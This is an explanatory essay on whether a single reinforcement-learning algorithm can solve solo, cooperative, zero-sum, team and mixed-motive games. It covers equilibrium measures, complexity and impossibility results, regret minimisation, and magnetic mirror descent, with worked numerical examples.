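# Can one algorithm and one set of parameters master solo, cooperative, competitive and mixed decision making?

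## What does it mean to ask for one algorithm for every kind of decision problem?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act by trial and error. The agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can observe, and a *learning rule* changes the policy based on experience. Some decision problems have only one agent. Others have several, whose interests may agree, conflict or partly overlap. Researchers have mostly developed separate methods for each case.

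In *Configurable Mirror Descent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) ask: "Can we develop a single algorithm to tackle ALL categories of decision-making problems?" Their first attempt is a learning rule with a controller that adjusts its settings to a chosen goal. To explain why a single algorithm would be useful, they imagine a company that sells general-purpose household robots, whose customers will ask for tasks the company did not foresee. Loading a dishwasher takes one agent, carrying a sofa takes two with the same aim, and a card game has a winner and a loser. Using a different algorithm for each kind of task would complicate both the robot's development and its user interface. With a single algorithm, the user would only have to configure "one set of parameters" for any new task.

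### Four categories, and two meanings of "mixed"

The categories are easiest to recognise in games. An Atari video game is *solo* because a single player tries to raise a score against a fixed program. Hanabi is *cooperative* because the players build up one common score. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own, and they use a limited supply of hints. Two-player hold'em poker is *competitive*, and more exactly *zero-sum*, because every chip one player wins is a chip the other loses. Li and colleagues give football as the example of the last category, *mixed cooperative and competitive*.

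Football, however, is only one kind of game that researchers call mixed. It is a *team game*, in which teams oppose each other and the members of a team share a reward. Diplomacy, a board game whose players negotiate non-binding alliances, is a *mixed-motive game*, in which any two players have some interests in common and some in conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses "mixed" both for games with no restriction on the players' interests and for two teams in a zero-sum contest. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) uses it for a chase in which three slow predators with a common reward hunt one faster prey. The mixed games in Li and colleagues' own tests are three-player card games in which two players pool their winnings against the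 third, while Bargaining, where both sides can profit from a deal, is classed as "competitive". The label on a results table is therefore a poor guide to what an algorithm can do. "Mixed-motive" is narrower and unambiguous, and *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for agents that cooperate and compete at once, uses that term.

Learning can fail in different ways in the two kinds of game. In a team game, teammates have the same aim and opposing teams have contrary aims, so treating each team as a single player gives a zero-sum game. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, two suspects each choose whether to stay silent or accuse the other. In the version in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, both serve one year if both stay silent and three years if both accuse. If only one accuses, the accuser goes free and the other serves five. Accusing is better for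 each suspect whatever the other does, so two competent selfish learners each serve three years when they could have served one. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where no outcome is better for both sides than another.

Success at football is thus weak evidence that an algorithm will succeed at Diplomacy. Earlier research also suggests this. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) observed that attempts to extend single-agent learning rules to several agents had worked well in zero-sum and common-payoff games, but less well in games where the rewards could take any form.

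### A common model

All these problems fit one mathematical description, the *partially observable stochastic game*. It consists of a set of agents, a set of world states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, a transition function, and one reward function per agent. At each step, every agent receives an observation of the current state, which may leave out a great deal (the opponent's cards, for instance), and picks an action. The transition function gives the probabilities of the next state based on the current state and the combined actions, and each agent receives its own reward. An agent chooses its actions using a policy, which can depend only on what that agent has observed and done so far. Each agent aims to maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than early ones.

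*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as one of the most general classes of games, and the familiar categories are special cases of it with added conditions.

| Kind of problem | Condition on the model | Example | What counts as solving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One agent | An Atari game | An optimal policy |
| Cooperative | Several agents with identical reward functions | Hanabi | An optimal joint policy |
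| Zero-sum | Two agents whose rewards always add to zero | Two-player poker | An equilibrium |
| Team | Identical rewards within a team, opposed rewards between teams | Football | An equilibrium between teams |
| Mixed-motive | Rewards neither identical nor wholly opposed | Diplomacy | An equilibrium, though some are much better than others |

In a simulator, one line of code can turn a game with general rewards into a cooperative one by giving every agent the same reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this line leaves the model unchanged but changes the question one asks about it. When agents share a reward, there is a best joint policy to look for, but when their rewards are distinct there is none, because what is best for one agent depends on what the others do and may not be best for them.

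Problems that fit the same model are not necessarily equally hard. A lone agent with a partial view can condense its history into probabilities over the hidden states and act on those. With a second agent, those probabilities are no longer enough, because the first agent must also predict what the second will do, which depends on observations the first has never seen. So the shared model guarantees that a programmer can run one algorithm on every kind of problem, but not that the algorithm will find a good answer. For some kinds of game, hardness results give reason to doubt that it will.

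### What counts as a solution

For solo and cooperative problems the yardstick is simple. Write $V(\pi)$ for the expected total reward under policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ for a policy that makes it as large as possible. The *optimality gap* is the shortfall:

$$\text{OptGap}(\pi) = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi)$$

In other settings, the usual target is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each throw with probability one third. Li and colleagues also consider the weaker *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint distribution of play in which no agent can gain by deciding in advance not to follow it.

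The game of Chicken, with the payoffs in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this second notion. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 6; if only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7; if neither swerves, both get 0. Suppose a mediator picks, with equal probability, one of the three outcomes in which at least one driver swerves, and instructs the drivers accordingly. Each driver then expects 5. A driver who ignores the mediator and commits beforehand to either action expects about 4.67 if the other still follows instructions, so neither has a reason to opt out. The mediator's random choice works because it coordinates the drivers and so rules out a crash. Independent policies can rule out a crash only if one of the drivers always swerves.

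To measure the distance from a Nash equilibrium, researchers add up what each agent could gain by deviating. If $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone else, then

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \Big]$$

This is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. (In a team game the sum runs over teams, since two teammates may be able to improve together when neither can alone.) With one agent it reduces to the optimality gap, but NashConv cannot serve for every kind of problem because it can be zero for a poor joint policy in a cooperative game. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, with numbers added here, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Together they earn 10 if both choose 1, nothing if both choose 0, and −5 if they differ. When both choose 0, either would lose by switching alone, so NashConv is zero,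 but the optimality gap is 10. Every optimal joint policy in a cooperative game is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

*Exploitability* is a measure for two-player zero-sum games. For a single player's policy, it is the value of the game minus what the policy gets against its worst-case opponent. The value of the game is what that player gets when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the value is 0. A player who always plays rock gets −1 against an opponent who always plays paper, so the exploitability of that policy is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible in this game. A player who randomises evenly gets 0 on average against every opponent and has exploitability 0.

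Published figures usually describe a pair of policies, but conventions differ. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a library of games for reinforcement learning, divides NashConv by the number of players. If both players always play rock, the score is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If one of them switches to choosing each move with equal probability, the score falls to 0.5, although the remaining rock player is as easy to beat as before. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) takes the larger of the two players' exploitabilities, which is 1 in both cases.

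Game size is a more serious obstacle, because an exact calculation has to traverse the whole game tree. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) puts the number of decision points in two-player no-limit hold'em at about 10<sup>160</sup>. In large games, researchers can instead train an opponent to attack the policy. If the attack succeeds, it proves that the policy has a weakness, but it may fail only because the opponent learned badly.

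Choosing a measure also means choosing a goal, and Shoham and colleagues complained that researchers often left theirs unstated. Their example was rock-paper-scissors. The winner of a 2005 tournament in Toronto with 495 entrants claimed to read his opponents' minds, whereas an equilibrium player would have broken even on average against everyone and been eliminated early. The paper distinguishes five aims for research on multi-agent learning: to compute the solutions of games, to describe how people and other natural agents learn, to find which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another, to design controllers that work well together, and to design an agent that earns a high reward against the others it is likely to meet. Not everyone accepted the list. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, thought only some of its categories were important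 for economics, and Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, argued that the subject is too broad for game theory to frame usefully.

The distinction matters for the household robot because the robot's usefulness falls under the last of the five aims, whereas a low NashConv is a success under the first. A robot that plays cards at equilibrium is safe from exploitation by its owner, but it may not play well with or against that particular household.

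### How the policies are learned

A *policy-gradient method* shifts probability towards actions that did better than expected. In the standard formula, which Du and colleagues give, the policy has adjustable numbers $\theta$ and the method moves them in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, Q(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The second factor is the change in $\theta$ that would make the action more likely, and the first decides how strongly to push. Programmers commonly subtract the expected return from $Q$, which leaves the average direction unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is the best-known method of this family. It discourages any single update from moving the policy very far, because a large step based on a small sample of experience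 can ruin a policy that was working.

When a game needs other players, the policy can train through *self-play*, playing against or with copies of itself that improve as it does. As long as the other agents' policies stay fixed, each agent faces an ordinary solo problem, and Garrido-Merchán proves that solving it gives a best response to those policies. But when all the agents learn at the same time, each agent's updates change the problem the others face, and the convergence guarantees of solo learning no longer apply.

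A *tabular method* stores a separate policy entry for every situation, so it can be analyzed exactly but is practical only for small games. Li and colleagues tested on fifteen games with between 6 and 936 decision points. They explain that an Atari game would be impractical for such methods because its observations are images, far too many to enumerate. *Deep learning* replaces the table with a neural network, whose *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, are shared across all situations. Experience in one situation then carries over to similar ones. But proofs about tables seldom apply to networks, so a rule that does well on tables needs to be tested again with a network.

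### Three claims behind the word "one"

For the household robot, "one set of parameters" means something like a form in which the user specifies an objective. The algorithm then learns a new policy for that task. Many readers would instead take the phrase to mean a single trained network that can already do every task. One learning rule, one way to specify objectives and one trained network are three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

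The most modest claim is that one learning rule suffices for every kind of decision problem, though researchers may choose new settings for each game. To support this claim, they have to run the same learning rule on every kind of problem, judge each result by a measure that suits the problem, and compare it with specialised methods that had as much tuning.

A bolder claim is that the *settings*, or hyperparameters, can also stay the same. These are numbers that people choose before training, such as the size of each update step. To test this claim, researchers must fix the settings first and then try them on problems that played no part in the choice. A paper that reports the best of many configurations for each game doesn't test it. Lee and colleagues came close to this design, using default settings throughout on four games with five random seeds each. Single-agent methods, including PPO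 and DQN (which trains a network to estimate $Q$), could keep up with specialised multi-agent methods in cooperative and competitive games where the agents saw everything. In the predator-prey chase, the agents learned to do well individually but failed to work with allies against enemies. The test covers only one or two small games of each kind, and it concerns only shared settings, because each game had its own networks. The paper's "parameter sharing" is between agents in the same game.

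The third claim is that one network, using the same weights throughout and no further training, acts well in every kind of problem. Only tests of one frozen network can support this claim, and the reader needs to know whether the test problems also appeared in training, since doing well at forty practised games is a lesser achievement than doing well at a new one. Success would not settle the other two claims, because a network can learn by imitating recorded play from specialists trained with different learning rules and settings. This would produce one set of weights without showing that a single rule could have produced all the specialists.

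## Does theory allow one learning rule to solve every kind of game?

A single-player decision problem is formally a two-player zero-sum game in which the second player has no choices to make. For example, an Atari game becomes a two-player zero-sum game if we add a second player whose only action is to wait and who loses whatever the first player scores. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, the first player's policy is a best response to waiting, so it is also optimal in the original Atari game. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, build on this by treating equilibrium as a generalisation of optimality.

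The inclusions continue up to the partially observable stochastic game, which includes every category as a special case. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. A computer could therefore go through a fine grid of joint policies, compute NashConv for each and stop when the result is close enough to zero. In a cooperative game, it would search the whole grid and keep the joint policy with the highest reward. So a universal solver exists in principle. A program that inspects the reward functions and then calls a specialist method for that category would also qualify. The remaining theoretical questions are how long a solver must take and which solution a learning rule will reach when a game has several.

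### What each kind of problem costs

Complexity theory measures how the worst-case running time of the best possible algorithm grows with the length of the problem's description. For a problem in the class P, the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube. For a problem in NP, a computer can at least check a proposed solution that quickly. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, but solving it may take far more time. NEXP contains problems for which even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time, partly because the solution itself may be exponentially long. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Most researchers believe these classes all differ, but they have proved only some of the differences, including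 that P is smaller than NEXP.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium. Solving one is like searching a huge road map on which each town has at most one road in and one road out. If one town is a dead end, there must be at least one other, and the task is to find such a town. Following the road from the first dead end always leads to another, but it may pass through exponentially many towns, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

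| Problem | How it is described | What the solver must find | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo, state fully visible | Table of states | Optimal policy | P-complete |
| Solo, state partly hidden | Table of states | Optimal policy | PSPACE-complete |
| Cooperative, separate observations | Table of states | Optimal joint policy | NEXP-complete |
| Two-player zero-sum | Game tree | Nash equilibrium | In P |
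| Team against one player | Game tree | The team's best policy | NP-complete |
| Two against two | Payoff table | Any approximate Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
| Two players, any interests | Payoff table | Any Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete |

The second column matters when comparing rows because a table of states is compact, whereas a game tree lists every possible course of play. With two actions and two observations at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion courses of play. Rewriting a solo problem with hidden states as a zero-sum game tree can therefore make its description exponentially longer, so the inclusion argument doesn't provide a fast method for solving such problems. It does show that a zero-sum game described by a table of states is at least as hard as the corresponding solo problem.

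*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) contains the two solo results. When the agent sees the full state, it can work backwards from the last step, finding the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow. When part of the state is hidden, the best action can depend on everything the agent has observed, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

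Two-player zero-sum games on trees can be solved efficiently using the *sequence form*, which Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2022), in *Team Belief DAG*, trace to work by Romanovskii in 1962 and by Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel in the 1990s. A player with 20 decision points and two actions at each has about a million deterministic policies, so a table of all of them soon becomes too large to use. Working with the probability of each action avoids the table, but the expected payoff then contains products of many of the player's own probabilities. The sequence form instead assigns one number to each sequence of the player's own actions, the product of the probabilities along it. The number for a sequence must equal the sum of the numbers for its continuations at the next decision point, which is a linear constraint. The expected payoff is also linear in each player's numbers when the other player's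 are fixed, so standard linear programming finds an equilibrium. The method requires *perfect recall*, meaning that a player never forgets what it has seen or done.

Cooperation has the highest computational complexity of the settings in the table, although it looks easier than conflict. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents with a common reward and separate observations. An earlier version by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman has a simpler proof, which turns a tiling puzzle into a cooperative game. The puzzle is to cover a square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles are compatible. In the game, the environment picks two cells at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its cell without knowing the other's.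 The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same cell, incompatible tiles for neighbouring cells or the wrong tile for the top left corner. They can avoid every loss only if both have memorised the same valid tiling of the whole grid. A short game can therefore require an exponentially large plan. For a grid with 1,024 cells on each side, revealing the positions takes 40 steps, but the tiling has more than a million cells.

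This problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, because P and NEXP are known to differ. The hardness of the problems in the other rows depends on unproved beliefs. These results also assume that the game has fewer steps than states. If the game's length is unlimited, the cooperative problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

Separate observations also cause trouble in team games. Treating a team as one player keeps the game zero-sum, but when the members cannot communicate, the combined player lacks perfect recall because it "forgets" one member's cards whenever another member moves. The sequence form then no longer applies. The members may also be unable to randomise together. Suppose that two teammates each show heads or tails, and that they win if their coins match and the opponent fails to guess which side they show. With a secret shared coin flip they win half the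 time, but if each randomises alone they can guarantee only a quarter. If the opponent had to commit to a guessing policy first, the teammates could win at least half the time even without a shared flip. The result therefore depends on who commits first, which never happens in an ordinary two-player zero-sum game.

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, defined the team-maxmin equilibrium, the best a team can do against a single adversary when its members randomise independently. No Nash equilibrium is better for the team, but the worst one can be much worse, as *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes. On a game tree, finding the value of the best team policy against one player is NP-complete. Zhang and colleagues proved that the complexity rises to classes above NP when two teams play each other, and that it is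 higher still when teammates must randomise separately.

A solver could settle for any Nash equilibrium between the teams, even a poor one. This helps when a team faces a single adversary. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) mentions an approximation method for that case whose running time grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. But Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (June 2026) that with two players on each side, no such method exists unless P equals PPAD. In this sense, two-against-two games are as hard as games with arbitrary interests. The researchers see this as an explanation for earlier findings that certain natural learning algorithms fail to converge in such games.

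Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) and Chen, Deng and Teng (2009) showed that finding a Nash equilibrium in games with arbitrary interests is PPAD-complete, even with two players. Looking for a particular kind of equilibrium is harder still, since it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium, or whether it has one with a given payoff.

Giving every player the same policy, as self-play often does, does not remove the difficulty either. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) cites a proof by Ghosh and Hollender (2024) that, in cooperative games where two players have interchangeable roles, finding an equilibrium in which both use the same policy is complete for CLS. CLS is a class of problems inside PPAD that also has no known fast algorithms.

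### Learning without knowing the others' payoffs

Lack of information, as well as running time, can limit a learning rule. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a rule *uncoupled* if how a player changes policy may depend on everyone's current policies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one such equilibrium.

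The theorem concerns rules under which policies change continuously and smoothly over time, in a direction that depends only on the current policies, without memory or chance. Convergence must also be stable, so that small disturbances near the equilibrium die out exponentially. The players need not be rational or even try to raise their payoffs.

One of the two proofs uses a game for three players in a circle. Each chooses one of two actions and scores 1 for differing from the next player, so the only equilibrium is for all three to choose each action with probability one half. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that differing from player 1 is worth a little more with one action than with the other, then in the new equilibrium player 1 chooses the first action with some probability $y$ near one half, while players 2 and 3 stay at one half. A convergent rule must leave player 1's strategy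 unchanged at this new equilibrium. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1's strategy unchanged at that point in the original game.

This holds for every $y$ close to one half. If player 1 alone strays from the original equilibrium, nothing pulls player 1 back, and the same is true of the other two. Write $x_i$ for the probability that player $i$ chooses the first action and $f_i$ for the speed at which it changes. Then at the equilibrium

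$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_2} + \frac{\partial f_3}{\partial x_3} = 0$$

This sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives. The eigenvalues describe how fast small disturbances grow or shrink. Stability requires all of them to have negative real parts, so their sum could not be zero.

The theorem applies to any family that contains all the games in a small neighbourhood of this one, so the failure does not depend on an exact coincidence in the payoffs. Uncoupled rules that converge do exist for some special families, including two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, in which one common function tracks each player's gain from changing policy. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that in these families one player's payoffs determine the other's. A specialist method for zero-sum games can therefore use information that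 a universal rule does not have.

Agents that each run a policy-gradient method on their own rewards are uncoupled, but the theorem covers only an idealised version of their training, because real training is noisy and moves in steps. The theorem does not cover the controller that Li and colleagues add to their learning rule, because the controller adjusts the settings using a measure computed from all the agents' payoffs.

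In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) showed that random experimentation and memory of the last two rounds can also guarantee that uncoupled players reach a pure equilibrium (one without randomisation) whenever the game has one. But the players find it by searching, and the guarantee doesn't limit how long the search takes.

### When the players know everything

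In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) dropped the restriction on information and let rules use all the players' payoffs. They proved that for some games, no rule converges to the Nash equilibria under the following conditions. The next joint policy must be a continuous and deterministic function of the current one, and the players must stay put once they are at any Nash equilibrium. Convergence requires a continuous score that falls steadily everywhere except at the equilibria and has the same value throughout any connected set of equilibria.

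The proof needs only one game, with two players and three actions each. The game's equilibria form a closed loop inside the four-dimensional space of joint policies, which is solid like a ball and has no hole. A rule that met the conditions would gradually carry the entire space into a thin tube around the loop. This is impossible because the tube has a hole, and a continuous motion of this sort cannot turn a solid without a hole into one with a hole.

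Critics can fairly object that the game is unusual, because almost every game is *nondegenerate*. For two players, this means roughly that the payoffs contain no exact ties of the kind that produce a continuous set of equilibria. Milionis and colleagues give a rule that does converge in nondegenerate games, which is to choose one equilibrium and head straight for it. This hardly counts as learning, since someone must solve the game before the first step. They also extended their impossibility theorem to approximate equilibria, where it holds for a whole region of games and not just for isolated ones. The longer preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), allows an error of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. However, the extension needs the stronger assumption that players stay put at every approximate equilibrium, not just at exact ones.

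*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026), which shares two authors with the theorem, narrows the theorem's meaning. It argues that the real barrier is the amount of computation each step requires. It conjectures that if some rule converged to a Nash equilibrium in every game, and each of its steps could be computed in polynomial time, then P would equal PPAD, even if the rule took exponentially many steps. The paper proves a weaker version, in which such a rule also comes with an easily computed score of its progress. That rule would imply that PPAD equals CLS, which most researchers doubt. The general conjecture remains open, and the paper shows that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle it. Mathematicians have therefore not ruled out a practical learning rule for Nash equilibria in all ordinary games, but nobody has found one in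 seven decades of trying, and there is now a plausible explanation for that failure.

### A guarantee that holds in every finite game

The prospects improve if the target is a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. The central notion is *regret*, the difference between what a player earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the others. If $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $a^t$ the joint action in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

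$$R_i^T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t) \,\big]$$

where $a_{-i}^t$ stands for the actions of everyone else. In a game with several steps, $a$ ranges over complete deterministic policies.

A rule has *vanishing regret* if $R_i^T / T$ tends to zero (or below) whatever the other players do. Multiplicative weights is one such rule. It adjusts the probability of each action according to what that action would have earned in the last round. Its regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so over 10,000 rounds the total is around 100 units and the average around 0.01 per round. For game trees with perfect recall, counterfactual regret minimisation achieves the same kind of bound by minimising regret separately at each decision point.

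Suppose now that every player follows some rule with vanishing regret. Record the joint actions over $T$ rounds and imagine a mediator who draws one of those rounds at random and tells the players to repeat it. A player who opts out and always plays $a$ gains, on average,

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t) \,\big] \;\le\; \frac{R_i^T}{T}$$

The right-hand side tends to zero, so in the limit no player gains by opting out, which is the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. The proof holds for any number of players, whether or not their interests agree. The players also do not need to know one another's payoffs. Together with Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, this result shows that what a learning rule can achieve depends heavily on the equilibrium it targets.

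The guarantee is strongest in two categories. A lone player with vanishing regret earns, on average, as much as the best policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average policies approach a Nash equilibrium, and their possible gains from deviating sum to at most $(R_1^T + R_2^T)/T$. One learning rule thus provably handles both solo problems and two-player zero-sum games, at least when they are small enough for an explicit game tree.

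Even in zero-sum games, play from round to round can cycle or become chaotic while its average converges, according to proofs cited in Milionis and colleagues' preprint. A programmer then has to store or reconstruct the average policy, which is awkward with a neural network because averaging the weights does not average the policies. Magnetic mirror descent, the update rule that Sokota and colleagues study, avoids this problem in two-player zero-sum games because the policy itself converges to a slightly smoothed equilibrium.

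Outside those two categories, a coarse correlated equilibrium can be a poor result. In the earlier cooperative game, two agents earn 10 if both choose 1, nothing if both choose 0 and −5 if they differ. If both choose 0 in every round, neither has any regret, because switching alone would have earned −5. For either agent, 0 is the better choice whenever the other picks it with probability above three quarters. Agents that both start in that range can therefore learn to earn nothing, which is consistent with the theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma a poor result is certain, because accusing is always better for the individual, so the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both to accuse. Regret compares a player's results with what alternative choices would have earned if the other player had acted the same way, so it ignores any cooperation the player could have encouraged.

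A coarse correlated equilibrium can also be implausible. Suppose two friends each gain 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. Each can walk to either of two cafés, or take a taxi to the second at a cost of 0.1. A mediator tosses a coin and sends both on foot to the first café or both by taxi to the second. Each friend gains 0.95 on average. A friend who opts out in advance and always walks to the same café meets the other friend only half the time and averages 0.5, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet neither friend has a reason to take the taxi, since walking to the second café is better by 0.1 whatever the other does.

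Some learning rules do better than this example suggests. Under multiplicative weights, the probability of taking the taxi would shrink towards zero, because walking to the same café would have earned more in every round. Other uncoupled rules converge to the set of *correlated equilibria*, a stricter notion in which no player gains by disobeying the mediator's instruction after hearing it. This excludes the taxi but not the cooperative game's worthless equilibrium.

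### Do the hard cases matter in practice?

Hardness proofs concern the hardest games that a description can encode. For example, Anagnostides and colleagues construct games whose equilibria represent the states of a logical circuit, which a household robot is unlikely to face. Many natural problems have structure that makes them easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the cooperative problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete when each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world and its own observations, and the agents' observations together reveal the full state. If the agents also share a single goal state and every action carries the same penalty, the problem is in P.

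Typical games can also be easier to solve than the worst ones. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies simple rules by which players revise their actions over time. With three or more players, no such rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, except in some of the smallest cases. But when there are many players relative to the number of actions, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in most of the games that have one.

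That is only partly encouraging, because random games resemble football or Diplomacy no more than circuit games do, and many games have no pure equilibrium. Learning can also fail to converge even in small games, such as Hart and Mas-Colell's example with three players and two actions each. Numerical studies that Milionis and colleagues cite suggest that chaotic learning is typical in general games.

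The hardness results also apply to specialized methods, so they are weaker evidence against a single learning rule than they may appear. A method designed only for cooperative games with separate observations has to solve the same NEXP-complete problem as a universal one. In solo problems and two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, a universal rule can match the guarantees of specialized methods, though not necessarily their speed. In cooperative, team and mixed-motive games, neither kind of method can guarantee a good solution with a reasonable amount of computation in every case, so comparing them requires experiments.

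## How can one update rule serve both a lone agent and two opponents?

Regret minimisation has guarantees for both solo problems and two-player zero-sum games, but in zero-sum games the guarantee applies to the players' average policies. *Magnetic mirror descent* (MMD) covers both settings with the agent's final policy. Sokota and colleagues derived it from mirror descent, a standard optimisation method, by adding a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, which they call the *magnet*.

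At each step, the agent estimates what every action would earn on average against the other players' current policies. Write $q_t(a)$ for this value, $\pi_t$ for the current policy and $\rho$ for the magnet. The next policy $\pi_{t+1}$ is the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, q_t(a) \;-\; \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

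The first term alone would move all the probability to whichever action currently looks best. The last term penalizes large changes, and a larger *step size* $\eta$ weakens this penalty. Its reference point moves with the policy, so it slows learning without limiting where the policy can end up. The middle term does limit where the policy can end up, because the magnet stays fixed, and a larger $\alpha$ keeps the policy closer to it. Researchers usually choose the uniformly random policy as the magnet, which makes the middle term in effect a bonus for unpredictability.

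The maximum has a closed form, which makes each update cheap:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \big[\, \pi_t(a)\; \rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta q_t(a)} \,\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, this is the multiplicative weights rule. With two actions and a uniform magnet, the formula is simplest in terms of the *log-odds* $x$, the logarithm of the first action's probability divided by the second's. If $\Delta_t$ is the first action's value minus the second's, then

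$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t + \eta\, \Delta_t}{1 + \alpha\eta}$$

The numerator moves the policy towards the better action, and the denominator shrinks the result towards zero, where both actions are equally likely.

### One setting in four games

Suppose that $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ throughout, so that each step adds $0.1\,\Delta_t$ to the log-odds and divides by 1.02.

In a solo choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, $\Delta_t$ is always 1. The log-odds rise until the two effects balance at $1/\alpha = 5$, and the gap to that value halves every 35 steps. The agent then picks the better action with probability 0.993, so the penalty reduces its expected reward by 0.7%.

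Matching pennies is a zero-sum game. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability. Let $x$ and $y$ be the players' log-odds of showing heads. Close to the equilibrium, the first player's $\Delta$ is approximately $y$ and the second's is approximately $-x$, so the updates become

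$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{x_t + 0.1\, y_t}{1.02}, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx \frac{y_t - 0.1\, x_t}{1.02}$$

Each step therefore rotates the point $(x, y)$ by about 6 degrees around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}/(1+\alpha\eta) \approx 0.985$. After one full circuit, or about 63 steps, 39% of the original distance is left.

Without the penalty, the factor is 1.005 and play spirals outwards, with its distance from equilibrium growing by about 37% on each of the first few circuits. This cycling makes self-play unreliable. When the second player leans towards heads, the first shows more heads in order to match. The second then moves to tails and the first follows, which gives the second a reason to return to heads. Each player improves against the opponent's current strategy, but neither gets closer to equilibrium. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024),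 in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, say that ordinary deep reinforcement learning is prone to the same problem in games such as hold'em poker.

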